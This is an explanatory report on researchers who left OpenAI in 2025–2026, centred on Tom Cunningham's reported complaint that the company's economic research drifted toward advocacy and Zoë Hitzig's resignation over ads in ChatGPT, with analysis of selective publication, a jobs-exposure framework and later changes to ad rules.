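# OpenAI departures of 2025–2026 over research integrity, product direction and monetization

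## Who left OpenAI, and what was the company changing at the time?

At least eight researchers and managers left OpenAI, the American company that makes the AI chatbot ChatGPT, between September 2025 and October 2026. Several objected, in public or in messages to colleagues, to what the company published, what it built or how it planned to make money. The two central cases are Tom Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig, who both co-authored a large study of ChatGPT's users that OpenAI released in 2025. Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 and reportedly told colleagues that economic research at OpenAI was turning into advocacy. Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026 as ads came to ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times.

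### From laboratory to consumer product

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a research organisation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had about thirty employees when the researcher Jerry Tworek joined in 2019, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview Tworek gave days after announcing his departure.

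ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), recalls in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company released it as a "research preview" to see what people would do with it, and that no one predicted the scale of what came next. Her account of the growth also promotes the company, but the outline is not in dispute. Growth on that scale required outside money. In October 2024 OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and Meyer (2024) wrote in Fortune (*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*) that the need for such funding had gradually shifted the organisation toward its for-profit side.

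Annual recurring revenue (the current rate of repeat income, stated as a yearly sum) then rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to figures from Friar in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. The figure closest to Cunningham's departure is $10 billion, in June 2025. It excludes licence fees from Microsoft and large one-off deals, according to a news report reproduced by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer. Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Criticism as ChatGPT Introduces Advertising* puts the number at 800 million by the time Hitzig resigned. The investor-research site Sacra puts annualized revenue at $40 billion in July 2026, shortly before the last of the departures.

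Despite that revenue, OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars every quarter, Tangermann wrote in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* the week Hitzig resigned. He also noted that chief executive Sam Altman had called ads in ChatGPT a "last resort" two years earlier.

OpenAI announced its first ad tests on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which also announced the US launch of ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month plan. The ads were to appear at the bottom of answers for American users on the free and Go plans. Goldman (2026), reporting for Fortune, called them an important new source of revenue. Two days after the announcement, in a passage quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, Friar described OpenAI's business as a mix of subscriptions for consumers and teams, a free tier supported by ads and commerce, and fees from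 developers who build on its models. Friar used the present tense for the ads, although the company had only just said that testing would start in the coming weeks.

The change may also have affected the research staff. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to a summary by TechBriefly (2026).

### The Economic Research team

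Eight months before ChatGPT came out, *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* (Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out how OpenAI could study the economic effects of Codex, a version of its language model GPT-3 with extra training on public computer code. Codex wrote correct programs for 28.8% of a set of test problems. The agenda grouped the research questions into six areas: productivity, employment, skill development, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. Its proposed methods included giving the model to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms and comparing them with the rest, and tracking changes in the skills employers ask for in job postings.

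Much of the agenda is about harm. Manning and Mishkin's group treated the work as part of AI safety and coined the phrase "socio-economic safety" for the risk that language models could suddenly cut the demand for human labour, push more people from job to job or widen inequality. They wanted the results to inform government policy and the company's own decisions, including "if, when, and how" to release a new system. In a companion call for collaborators, OpenAI (2022) told outside economists that developers should support external research "rather than exclusively conducting research in-house", and offered some of them free access to its models. OpenAI also said in the call that recent evidence showed little immediate risk of mass unemployment from AI. The team began by publicly committing to study bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the 2022 agenda is a fair standard for judging what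 it published later.

By 2024 the economists were a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, one of the agenda's two lead authors. They belonged to AGI Readiness, a group that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable systems. On October 22, 2024, OpenAI named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji its first chief economist (OpenAI, 2024), and the Economic Research team moved from AGI Readiness to work under him. Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy at Duke University, had coordinated the Biden White House's $52 billion semiconductor programme and served as chief economist of the Commerce Department.

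His brief was to study how AI would affect growth and job creation, how building AI infrastructure affects the global economy, longer-term labour market trends, and how to help workers benefit. The announcement also mentions preparing for "challenges" and includes a more commercial aim, to help OpenAI serve its developers and help businesses "grow and compete". The tone is more optimistic than in 2022, but press releases about hires tend to be optimistic, so this one is weak evidence about the research that followed.

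The team's main public work under Chatterji was *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of consumer usage from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic and purpose, so that no researcher read the messages. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information-seeking or writing. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT creates economic value mainly by helping people make decisions, above all in knowledge-intensive jobs.

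The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American body that circulates economists' working papers, released the paper. Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* lists six of the paper's seven authors as affiliated with OpenAI and the seventh, David Deming, with Harvard. Hitzig held a Harvard fellowship alongside her OpenAI job. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, credits the paper to "OpenAI's Economic Research team" and Deming, which would make Hitzig part of the team, at least for this project.

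Accounts of the sample differ slightly, but not in a way that affects the findings. The company's summary reports 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a digest of the study, reports 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. The study's subject matters for the later disputes because it covered what people type into a consumer product, and the 2022 questions about lost jobs and inequality called for other kinds of data.

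### Miles Brundage's departure in 2024

The day after OpenAI appointed Chatterji, Miles Brundage, its head of AGI Readiness, announced that he was leaving after more than six years. His explanation is the closest precedent for the complaints of 2025 and 2026. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he gave several reasons and declined to rank them. He had too little time for research he thought important. OpenAI's publications also drew so much scrutiny from inside and outside the company that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its staff publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

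He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation from within, and that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. That argument would apply even at a company that did not censor its researchers, because readers would still discount what they wrote.

Brundage's post is friendly. He called the job he was leaving "essentially my dream job", advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, and said he was glad to see the company invest more in safety. His bluntest statement was that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. Altman was among those who commented on drafts. A spokesperson told Meyer that OpenAI was "excited to learn from his work and follow its impact", and the company offered Brundage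 funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

Others who left that year criticised OpenAI more harshly. Jan Leike, who joined the rival lab Anthropic, said that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Meyer also recalls an earlier dispute over publication, in which Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

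After Brundage left, OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness. The economists moved under Chatterji, and some projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment under Josh Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026, and Achiam became "chief futurist", according to a list of safety departures in Gizmodo.

### The departures, September 2025 to October 2026

- September 2025: Tom Cunningham leaves the Economic Research team.
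- Late 2025: Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, leaves, and later joins Anthropic.
- January 5, 2026: Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who led work on the reasoning model o1, announces his exit, to pursue research that is "hard to do at OpenAI".
- February 9, 2026: Zoë Hitzig resigns over the company's advertising strategy.
- March 2026: Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware leader, resigns over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as PC Gamer reports.
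- July 2026: Josh Achiam resigns as chief futurist.
- July 2026, within days of Achiam: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, leaves as OpenAI merges safety into its research division, a change that The Next Web describes.
- October 3, 2026: David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, explains in The Atlantic why he has resigned.

Around the time of Robinson's essay, news also broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that the reporting on Robinson did not connect the two events. The three are not on the list because they were dismissed rather than resigning in protest.

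### Signed and reported statements

The evidence about why these people left varies in quality. Some gave their reasons under their own names in an essay, post or interview (a signed statement). For others, there are only words or reasons that journalists attributed to them based on sources or leaked messages (a reported statement).

A signed statement establishes what a person was willing to say in public, though that person may be mistaken about the company or leave out a motive. With a reported statement, readers also have to trust everyone who passed it along, and small changes creep in. For example, Brundage wrote that the constraints had become too much for him, but Meyer's article said OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could say, which is a more serious accusation. Meyer also guessed that losing the economists to Chatterji may have been the final straw.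 That is possible, but Brundage's post does not mention it, and he did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment.

Hitzig and Robinson each gave their reasons in a signed essay. SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised Hitzig's two days after she left, and Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) covered Robinson's on the day it appeared. Tworek also gave his reasons under his own name, in a farewell memo posted on X and then on the podcast. This report takes Kalinowski's reasons from press coverage. News reports show that Vallone, Achiam and Heidecke left, but their inclusion on Gizmodo's list is not evidence that any of them had a complaint.

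The account of Cunningham's departure rests on a farewell message he wrote to colleagues, which sources described to WIRED. In eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED, he calls the team a "de facto advocacy arm". TechBriefly, drawing on the Financial Times, quotes him as using "informal" instead of "de facto", so at least one of the quotations is probably not verbatim. Cunningham now works at METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems. He lists the ChatGPT paper on his website but does not explain there why he left OpenAI.

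## Did OpenAI's economic research drift toward advocacy?

The charge against OpenAI's Economic Research team is that it released favourable findings more readily than unfavourable ones, so that the published record misleads even if each paper is sound. None of the press accounts of Cunningham's farewell message includes a claim that the team falsified anything. The evidence for selective publication is second-hand, though it comes from several people. OpenAI has since published research on jobs that AI may eliminate, which counts against the claim that it publishes only favourable findings, but no public evidence settles whether it favours them.

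### What the sources alleged

WIRED published the story in December 2025, about three months after Cunningham left. The story drew on four sources and internal documents, according to DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025). eWeek reports that Cunningham's message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. It also attributes his exit to frustration with limits on publishing certain kinds of work, but does not quote him on that.

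The more specific claims came from anonymous sources. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. An economist who used to work with OpenAI alleged that it increasingly published work that glorified its own technology, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

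These accounts give one example of the research at issue, the 2023 paper "GPTs are GPTs", in which OpenAI researchers and others rated how much language models could affect the tasks in each occupation. DigiconAsia writes that OpenAI scaled back studies like this one and had been reluctant to release them. But OpenAI released this paper and its economists still use the ratings, so the complaint makes sense only if it is about later work. None of the accounts names a study that OpenAI blocked.

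At least one other member of the team left in the same period. Gizmodo and Landymore attribute both departures to the dispute, while DigiconAsia reports only that a second person left. The second departure adds little to the evidence because the person is unnamed and no reason is quoted.

The team's place in the company makes the allegation more plausible. According to DigiconAsia, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who also directs its lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules. A finding that ChatGPT destroys jobs could make that lobbying harder. But complaints about publishing limits are older than this arrangement. The day after OpenAI appointed Chatterji, Brundage listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons for leaving.

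Some outlets made Cunningham's reported words harsher. Landymore wrote in Futurism that Cunningham had described the team as its employer's propaganda arm, but "propaganda" is Landymore's paraphrase. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) then attributed the word to the researchers. Propaganda suggests an intent to mislead, whereas advocacy can be truthful but selective. The wording closest to Cunningham's supports a claim about pressure on the team, but it does not show that he accused his colleagues of deceiving anyone.

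### What Cunningham has said under his own name

In notes from September 2025, Cunningham wrote that he would explain his reasons for leaving another time. He does not appear to have done so, and METR's staff profile of him lists the OpenAI job without comment. On his CV, Cunningham dates his work on the economic impact of AI to mid-2024, so he probably saw the team both before and after Chatterji took over that October.

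At METR, Cunningham works on measuring what AI can do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to robots in an orchard that pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones. If an agent can find, say, 40% of the possible improvements to a program, more spending on that agent will bring it closer to 40% but never past it. People, or a better agent, have to find the rest. Under this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress that then fades. Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that agents in March 2026 could make improvements worth a week of professional work (a month, in another passage of the paper), though running an agent twice would not double the gain.

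In July 2026 Cunningham came closer to the subject of his reported complaint. He had written a paper with eight other economists on how far AI could speed up AI research, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note he and a co-author wrote about that paper, credits AI companies with releasing "a lot of useful data" over the previous six months, some of it in OpenAI's documentation for its model GPT-5.6. It adds that the companies could release many more facts, and the paper includes a "wish list". This signed call for disclosure is addressed to the whole industry and concerns data on AI research, so it offers little evidence about the team he left. In August he and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration, according to METR's list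 of notes.

### OpenAI's replies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in a Slack message to staff after Cunningham left. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote, according to eWeek. He argued that OpenAI is both a research institution and an actor in the world, "the leading actor in fact", and that it releases what it studies, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". According to Landymore, Kwon also said the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects.

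In OpenAI's public reply, spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji. He called the team's analysis rigorous and said it helps OpenAI, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI and how it is shaping the economy, "including where benefits are emerging and where societal impacts or disruptions may arise".

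Neither reply answers the charge. Kwon rejects a ban on hard subjects, but he may have wanted the company either to publish bad news together with a proposed remedy or to hold it back until it had one, which would be a form of selective publication. Friedlander's statement is about how much the team studies, but a team can take on twice as many topics and still release favourable results more readily. eWeek writes that OpenAI denied suppressing research, but in the words it quotes, neither man says that the company has never held back a finding because it was unfavourable.

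### Why published papers cannot show what is missing

Selective publication can make an overall fall in employment look like a rise. Suppose a company's economists study ten industries that adopted its AI. Employment rises by 2% in six of them and falls by 5% in the other four, for an average fall of 0.8%. If the company publishes the six favourable studies and only one of the unfavourable ones, a reader who averages the seven papers finds a rise of 1%.

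All seven papers in the example are accurate, so an outside economist who repeated the studies would find no mistakes. The company could cite the one unfavourable paper as proof of its openness. A second company that had studied only those seven industries and published everything would have the same public record. An outsider would need a list of the studies each company had started, ideally made before the results came in, to tell the two apart. Even that list would leave out studies that managers had discouraged anyone from starting.

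The team's later output can therefore show only whether OpenAI is willing to publish any unwelcome findings and how it presents them.

### The 2026 jobs framework

The most relevant publication is *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report on which American jobs AI may affect first. It sorts 921 occupations into four groups based on three questions.

- **Can AI do much of the work?** The answer comes from the 2023 "GPTs are GPTs" ratings. Jobs with little exposure mostly go into a group with "less immediate change".
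- **Would cheaper output bring in enough new demand to keep the workers busy?** If so, the job may grow. Richmond had an OpenAI model estimate how much more people would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10%. If they would buy 15% more, the elasticity (the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price) is −1.5.
- **Does the job still need a person?** An OpenAI model judged whether law, human relationships or physical work keep someone in the role. Court reporters, for example, do highly exposed work, but in most places the law requires a human to certify the transcript. If a job needs people but demand will not grow enough, it will "reorganize", possibly with fewer workers. If it does not need them, it is at high risk of automation.

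Richmond then compared the groups with work-related use of ChatGPT by consumers in late 2025, and with US unemployment figures.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time matched by ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
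| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

The 18% comes to about 27 million jobs. Richmond stresses that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. Still, by publishing this table and advising governments to set up early-warning systems for the workers most at risk, OpenAI showed that it was willing to discuss displacement. The report also fits the milder reading of Kwon's message, because it suggests policies for each group. However, it appeared four months after the WIRED story, so it may reflect OpenAI's reaction to criticism rather than how the company treated such work while Cunningham was there.

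The weakest part of the method is the estimate of demand, which separates jobs that may shrink from jobs that may grow. Software developers and graphic designers have some of the highest elasticities, but those figures are a language model's guesses. Richmond acknowledges this and calls them no substitute for "high-quality causal evidence". The report describes the estimates as largely consistent with published research, but its figures for teachers range from −0.3 to −0.45, compared with −0.72 in a study from Wisconsin.

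Richmond presents the usage data as validation, since people use ChatGPT about three times as much for tasks in high-risk jobs as for tasks in jobs under less pressure. But the table shows almost the same use in jobs that are supposed to grow (22.7%) as in the jobs most at risk (23.8%). The data therefore support the distinction between exposed and unexposed work, but not the more hopeful claim that some exposed jobs will expand.

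The unemployment figures look reassuring because the rate rose most in the group expected to change least. But Richmond assigned unemployed people to their most recent occupation, so the comparison probably misses graduates who have never had a job. Gizmodo had pointed to early research suggesting that AI was already hurting people at the start of their careers.

The exposure ratings also date from 2023. Richmond notes that AI can now, in some formats, train users and meet with management, two software-developer tasks that count as less exposed. Ratings this old would tend to make the safest group too large. The closing caveats are mostly about the opposite error, that the framework may overstate how far AI replaces workers. Elsewhere, though, Richmond warns that automation could eventually become so cheap that growing demand no longer protects jobs.

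The presentation leans toward reassurance, though none of this is evidence of bad faith. Jobs that could face cuts, meaning those at high risk plus those that will "reorganize", make up 42% of US employment, but the report's key takeaways leave out that total. Kollmeyer's *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, in MarketWatch, led with "just 18%". Kollmeyer also wrote that jobs within the 18% were more likely to be reorganized or to expand than to disappear, but Richmond had said this of highly exposed jobs in general. OpenAI is not responsible for that mistake, but it did choose to file its web page for the study, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), under "Global Affairs", the side of the company that Lehane runs.

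### How the team chooses topics and reviews outside work

The team has described its priorities in an undated post, OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*. It studies the labour market, including layoffs; how companies reorganize around AI; and how the technology could change the economy, including who holds economic power. The economists write that AI is "transformational" and that their role is to "measure and inform, but not overclaim". Research on these topics could produce bad news, and the topics overlap with those of the 2022 agenda. But the team does not explain who approves a paper for release or what happens when a result is bad for OpenAI.

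In June 2026, OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, which gives selected academics access to company data for studies of AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026). Each project gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The suggested questions include job displacement, who is not benefiting from AI, and whether AI concentrates markets. The program partly meets the 2022 call for developers to support outside research. OpenAI lists fourteen individuals or teams in the first group, including Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley. Established academics have their own reputations to protect, so they would be harder to pressure than employees.

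The terms still give OpenAI some influence over what researchers publish. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) promises researchers independence in study design and analysis. But they must work with the data under a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings with the company and take any publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal when a company shares sensitive data, but "appropriate context" is vague enough to cover a request to soften a conclusion. Researchers must also produce at least one written output, but a memo is enough, so a project could meet its obligations without publishing anything.

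For a separate grant programme on teenagers' development, OpenAI says it will judge proposals partly on whether their results can be trusted, whether or not those results suit AI companies. The Exchange's request for proposals has no such criterion, though the criterion applies only to choosing projects and does not guarantee publication. OpenAI planned to choose the Exchange's first projects by the end of July 2026, and the shortest were to last two to six months, so it is too early to judge the Exchange by its results. A published Exchange paper that found substantial job losses would be better evidence of the Exchange's independence than the wording of its terms.

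## Why did Zoë Hitzig resign over ads, and have her fears come true?

Hitzig resigned because she expected ad revenue to lead OpenAI to break its promises about ChatGPT. By late 2026 there was no clear public evidence that OpenAI had broken any of its five ad principles. But it had relaxed several limits set at launch, most notably the one on ads near health topics, and it was selling ads much more aggressively.

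Hitzig resigned on Monday, February 9, 2026, the day OpenAI began testing ads on logged-in American adults who use the free tier or the Go plan. The New York Times published her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", on February 11, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

### The ad principles

In its January announcement, OpenAI set out five principles for ads:

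- Mission alignment: ads serve the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI keeps them separate and labels them clearly.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data behind their ads, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads.
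- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience above revenue.

The announcement also set some terms only for the test. OpenAI would not show ads on accounts it believed belonged to minors, or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Hitzig's essay lists placing ads below answers among the principles, but OpenAI had said only that ads would start there. The company can drop a test term without breaking a principle, though many users who read the announcement in January probably did not notice the difference.

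### Hitzig's argument

In the essay, which the Indian news site DT Next reprinted, Hitzig objected to building ads on what people had told ChatGPT. For years users had described their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to it, partly because they believed it had no ulterior agenda, creating what she called "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". Ads built on that archive, she argued, could manipulate people in ways that nobody has the tools to understand, let alone prevent. She didn't object to all advertising. "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical," she wrote, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads could be an important source of revenue.

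Hitzig thought the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried that later versions would not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Neither good behaviour in the first few months nor a growing ad business is therefore enough to show whether she was right.

Ads drew on users' chats from the first day. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions. Advertisers never see the chats, and users can switch off the use of past ones. Hiding chats from advertisers does little to prevent manipulation, since OpenAI can still use what it knows about someone to sell them things without sharing that information.

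### Facebook and daily use

Hitzig's main precedent is Facebook, which promised early on that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. The public record supports both parts of her account. Facebook introduced the votes in 2009, with results binding only if at least 30% of users took part, and abolished them in 2012 after turnout fell far short. The privacy finding she mentions comes from a 2011 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission alleged that changes Facebook made in December 2009 had exposed information that some users had set to private, such as their lists of friends.

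The comparison with Facebook shows that a company's voluntary promises can lapse within a few years. It gives weaker support to Hitzig's explanation, which blames an advertising model that rewarded engagement above all else. Facebook had other reasons to make profiles more public, such as attracting new members. The turnout rule also made the voting promise fragile from the start, and OpenAI has never offered its users a vote.

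Hitzig also pointed to engagement optimization, which means tuning a product so that people use it more often or for longer. She wrote that OpenAI reportedly "already optimises for daily active users anyway", probably by making the model more flattering. Her essay does not name the report, but it is probably a November 2025 New York Times investigation that described an internal goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of that year. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, adds that OpenAI declared an internal emergency in December 2025 to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

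Hitzig inferred the link from that goal to flattery, and she qualified it with "likely". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads* presented it as fact. Even if she is right, OpenAI would not have broken the letter of its principle, which concerns time spent in ChatGPT, because a company can want people to come back every day without wanting long visits. OpenAI also pursued daily use before it had any ads, so competition and subscriptions must have been reason enough. Ads add another reason, because every return visit is a chance to show one.

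### Three alternatives

Hitzig called the choice between ads and expensive subscriptions a false one and proposed three alternatives. One is an explicit cross-subsidy, in which one group of customers pays for another group's free or cheap service. For example, a property platform that uses AI to write listings its employees once wrote would pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a federal fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for poor households, and many states add a similar charge to electricity bills.

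Governments impose those charges on every supplier. If OpenAI alone added a surcharge, its business customers could move to a rival, so the idea probably needs a law. The surcharge could have started small. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations by chatbots, puts the ad pilot at roughly $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, or about 0.5% of the $20 billion a year OpenAI was already taking in. OpenAI presumably expects ads to bring in far more eventually.

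Hitzig would also accept ads under binding oversight. A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations OpenAI may use for targeting, which policy changes are material and what the company must tell users. She cites German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose content moderation rulings bind Meta. She concedes that critics doubt how effective Meta's board is. That board also has no power over how Meta uses personal data for ads. The practical problem is choosing who would represent the users. Volkswagen's workers are a defined electorate, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users in many countries, and the turnout in Facebook's votes suggests that few would take part.

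The last proposal is to put users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, keeps its members' health records encrypted and lets each member approve or refuse any request from researchers. An ethics board elected by the members also reviews the requests. But ad systems choose ads far too quickly for case-by-case consent. A trust could set standing rules instead, but it would then work much like the oversight board. OpenAI also has to process a conversation to answer it, wherever the records are stored. And unlike the surcharge, a trust brings in no money for free access.

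### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's central argument is that ads fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. On launch day, a spokesperson said the aim was "broader access to more powerful ChatGPT features" without losing users' trust, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Altman had made the case more combatively the week before, when Anthropic released commercials mocking ads in chatbots. He called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). AIChief also quotes him as saying that OpenAI was committed to free access "because we believe access creates agency".

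Hitzig agrees with much of the access argument. She noted in her essay that the top subscriptions to the leading chatbots cost $200 to $250 a month, and that Anthropic has only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. But her complaint is that nobody outside OpenAI can hold it to its rules, which the access argument doesn't address.

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products and helped build Facebook's ad business, told Heath that the ads would be more like Google's, which respond to what a person is looking for, than Facebook's. She said the model would have no information about an ad on the screen unless the user asked about it, and that ads would remain a minority of revenue for "probably forever". The comparison with Google is only partly right, because OpenAI also uses past chats when personalization is on. A minority share could still be a strong incentive, since one tenth of the $40 billion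 in annualized revenue that Sacra reported for July 2026 would be $4 billion a year.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Hitzig directly. ABC15 reported that the company did not respond to a request for comment from Scripps News. Altman's remarks came before her essay, and Heath recorded the interview with Simo on the Friday before Hitzig resigned. OpenAI came closest to a reply in a March 26 update, where it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed ads. It gave no figures, and people who did not notice that an ad had manipulated them would still trust ChatGPT.

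### The growth of the ad business

When the pilot launched, OpenAI reportedly asked brands to spend at least $200,000 to join (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US*, 2026). By August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. That month a study by SE Ranking, which sells marketing software, found ads on about 26% of commercial prompts (*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). In September, Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads were becoming more common in retail conversations among American desktop users.

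OpenAI sped up its ad sales push in the autumn. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* described a "flurry" of new products for advertisers, after a period when the ad business had sometimes looked like an afterthought. OpenAI may have cut prices because advertisers were getting poor results. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculated that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's rate of return, but one known account paid $1.72.

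One account is weak evidence about prices. But if the gap is typical, OpenAI has to charge less or make its ads more effective, and an obvious way to make them more effective is to use more of what it knows about each user. Hitzig predicted this kind of pressure. Growth and discounts alone don't break any promise, however, so her prediction should be judged by what happened to the rules.

### Changes to the rules

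OpenAI has altered several of the launch terms, as its help page, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, shows.

| Term | February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees ads | Logged-in US adults on the Free and Go tiers | Free and Go users in more countries, and some people who are not logged in |
| Where ads appear | Below answers | Below answers and, in a test, while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant one | Depends on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other factors |
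| Health | No ads near health topics | No ads near personal health topics |

OpenAI has retreated most clearly on health. In April, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026), the company stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. It still blocks them when someone discusses a sensitive health condition that they, a relative or a close friend has. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Some of those prompts may have been ordinary shopping questions, but in January OpenAI had ruled out ads near health topics with no exception for shopping.

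OpenAI also started taking ads from some health and finance companies. By August, it had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Approved American advertisers can now promote products such as dietary supplements, health insurance and personal loans.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has kept its promise, still in place, not to show ads near political topics. SE Ranking found ads on prompts in a "News & Politics" category, but those prompts may have been about other news. If they were about politics, OpenAI was breaking that promise, though not one of the five principles. The detailed policy is also narrower than the promise, covering only advocacy, persuasion and campaigning.

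Other changes gave users more protection. OpenAI published its review standards in May and added rules for advertisers in July. Its current policy also keeps ads out of conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Hitzig feared manipulation in these moments, so the exclusions matter if OpenAI can enforce them. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

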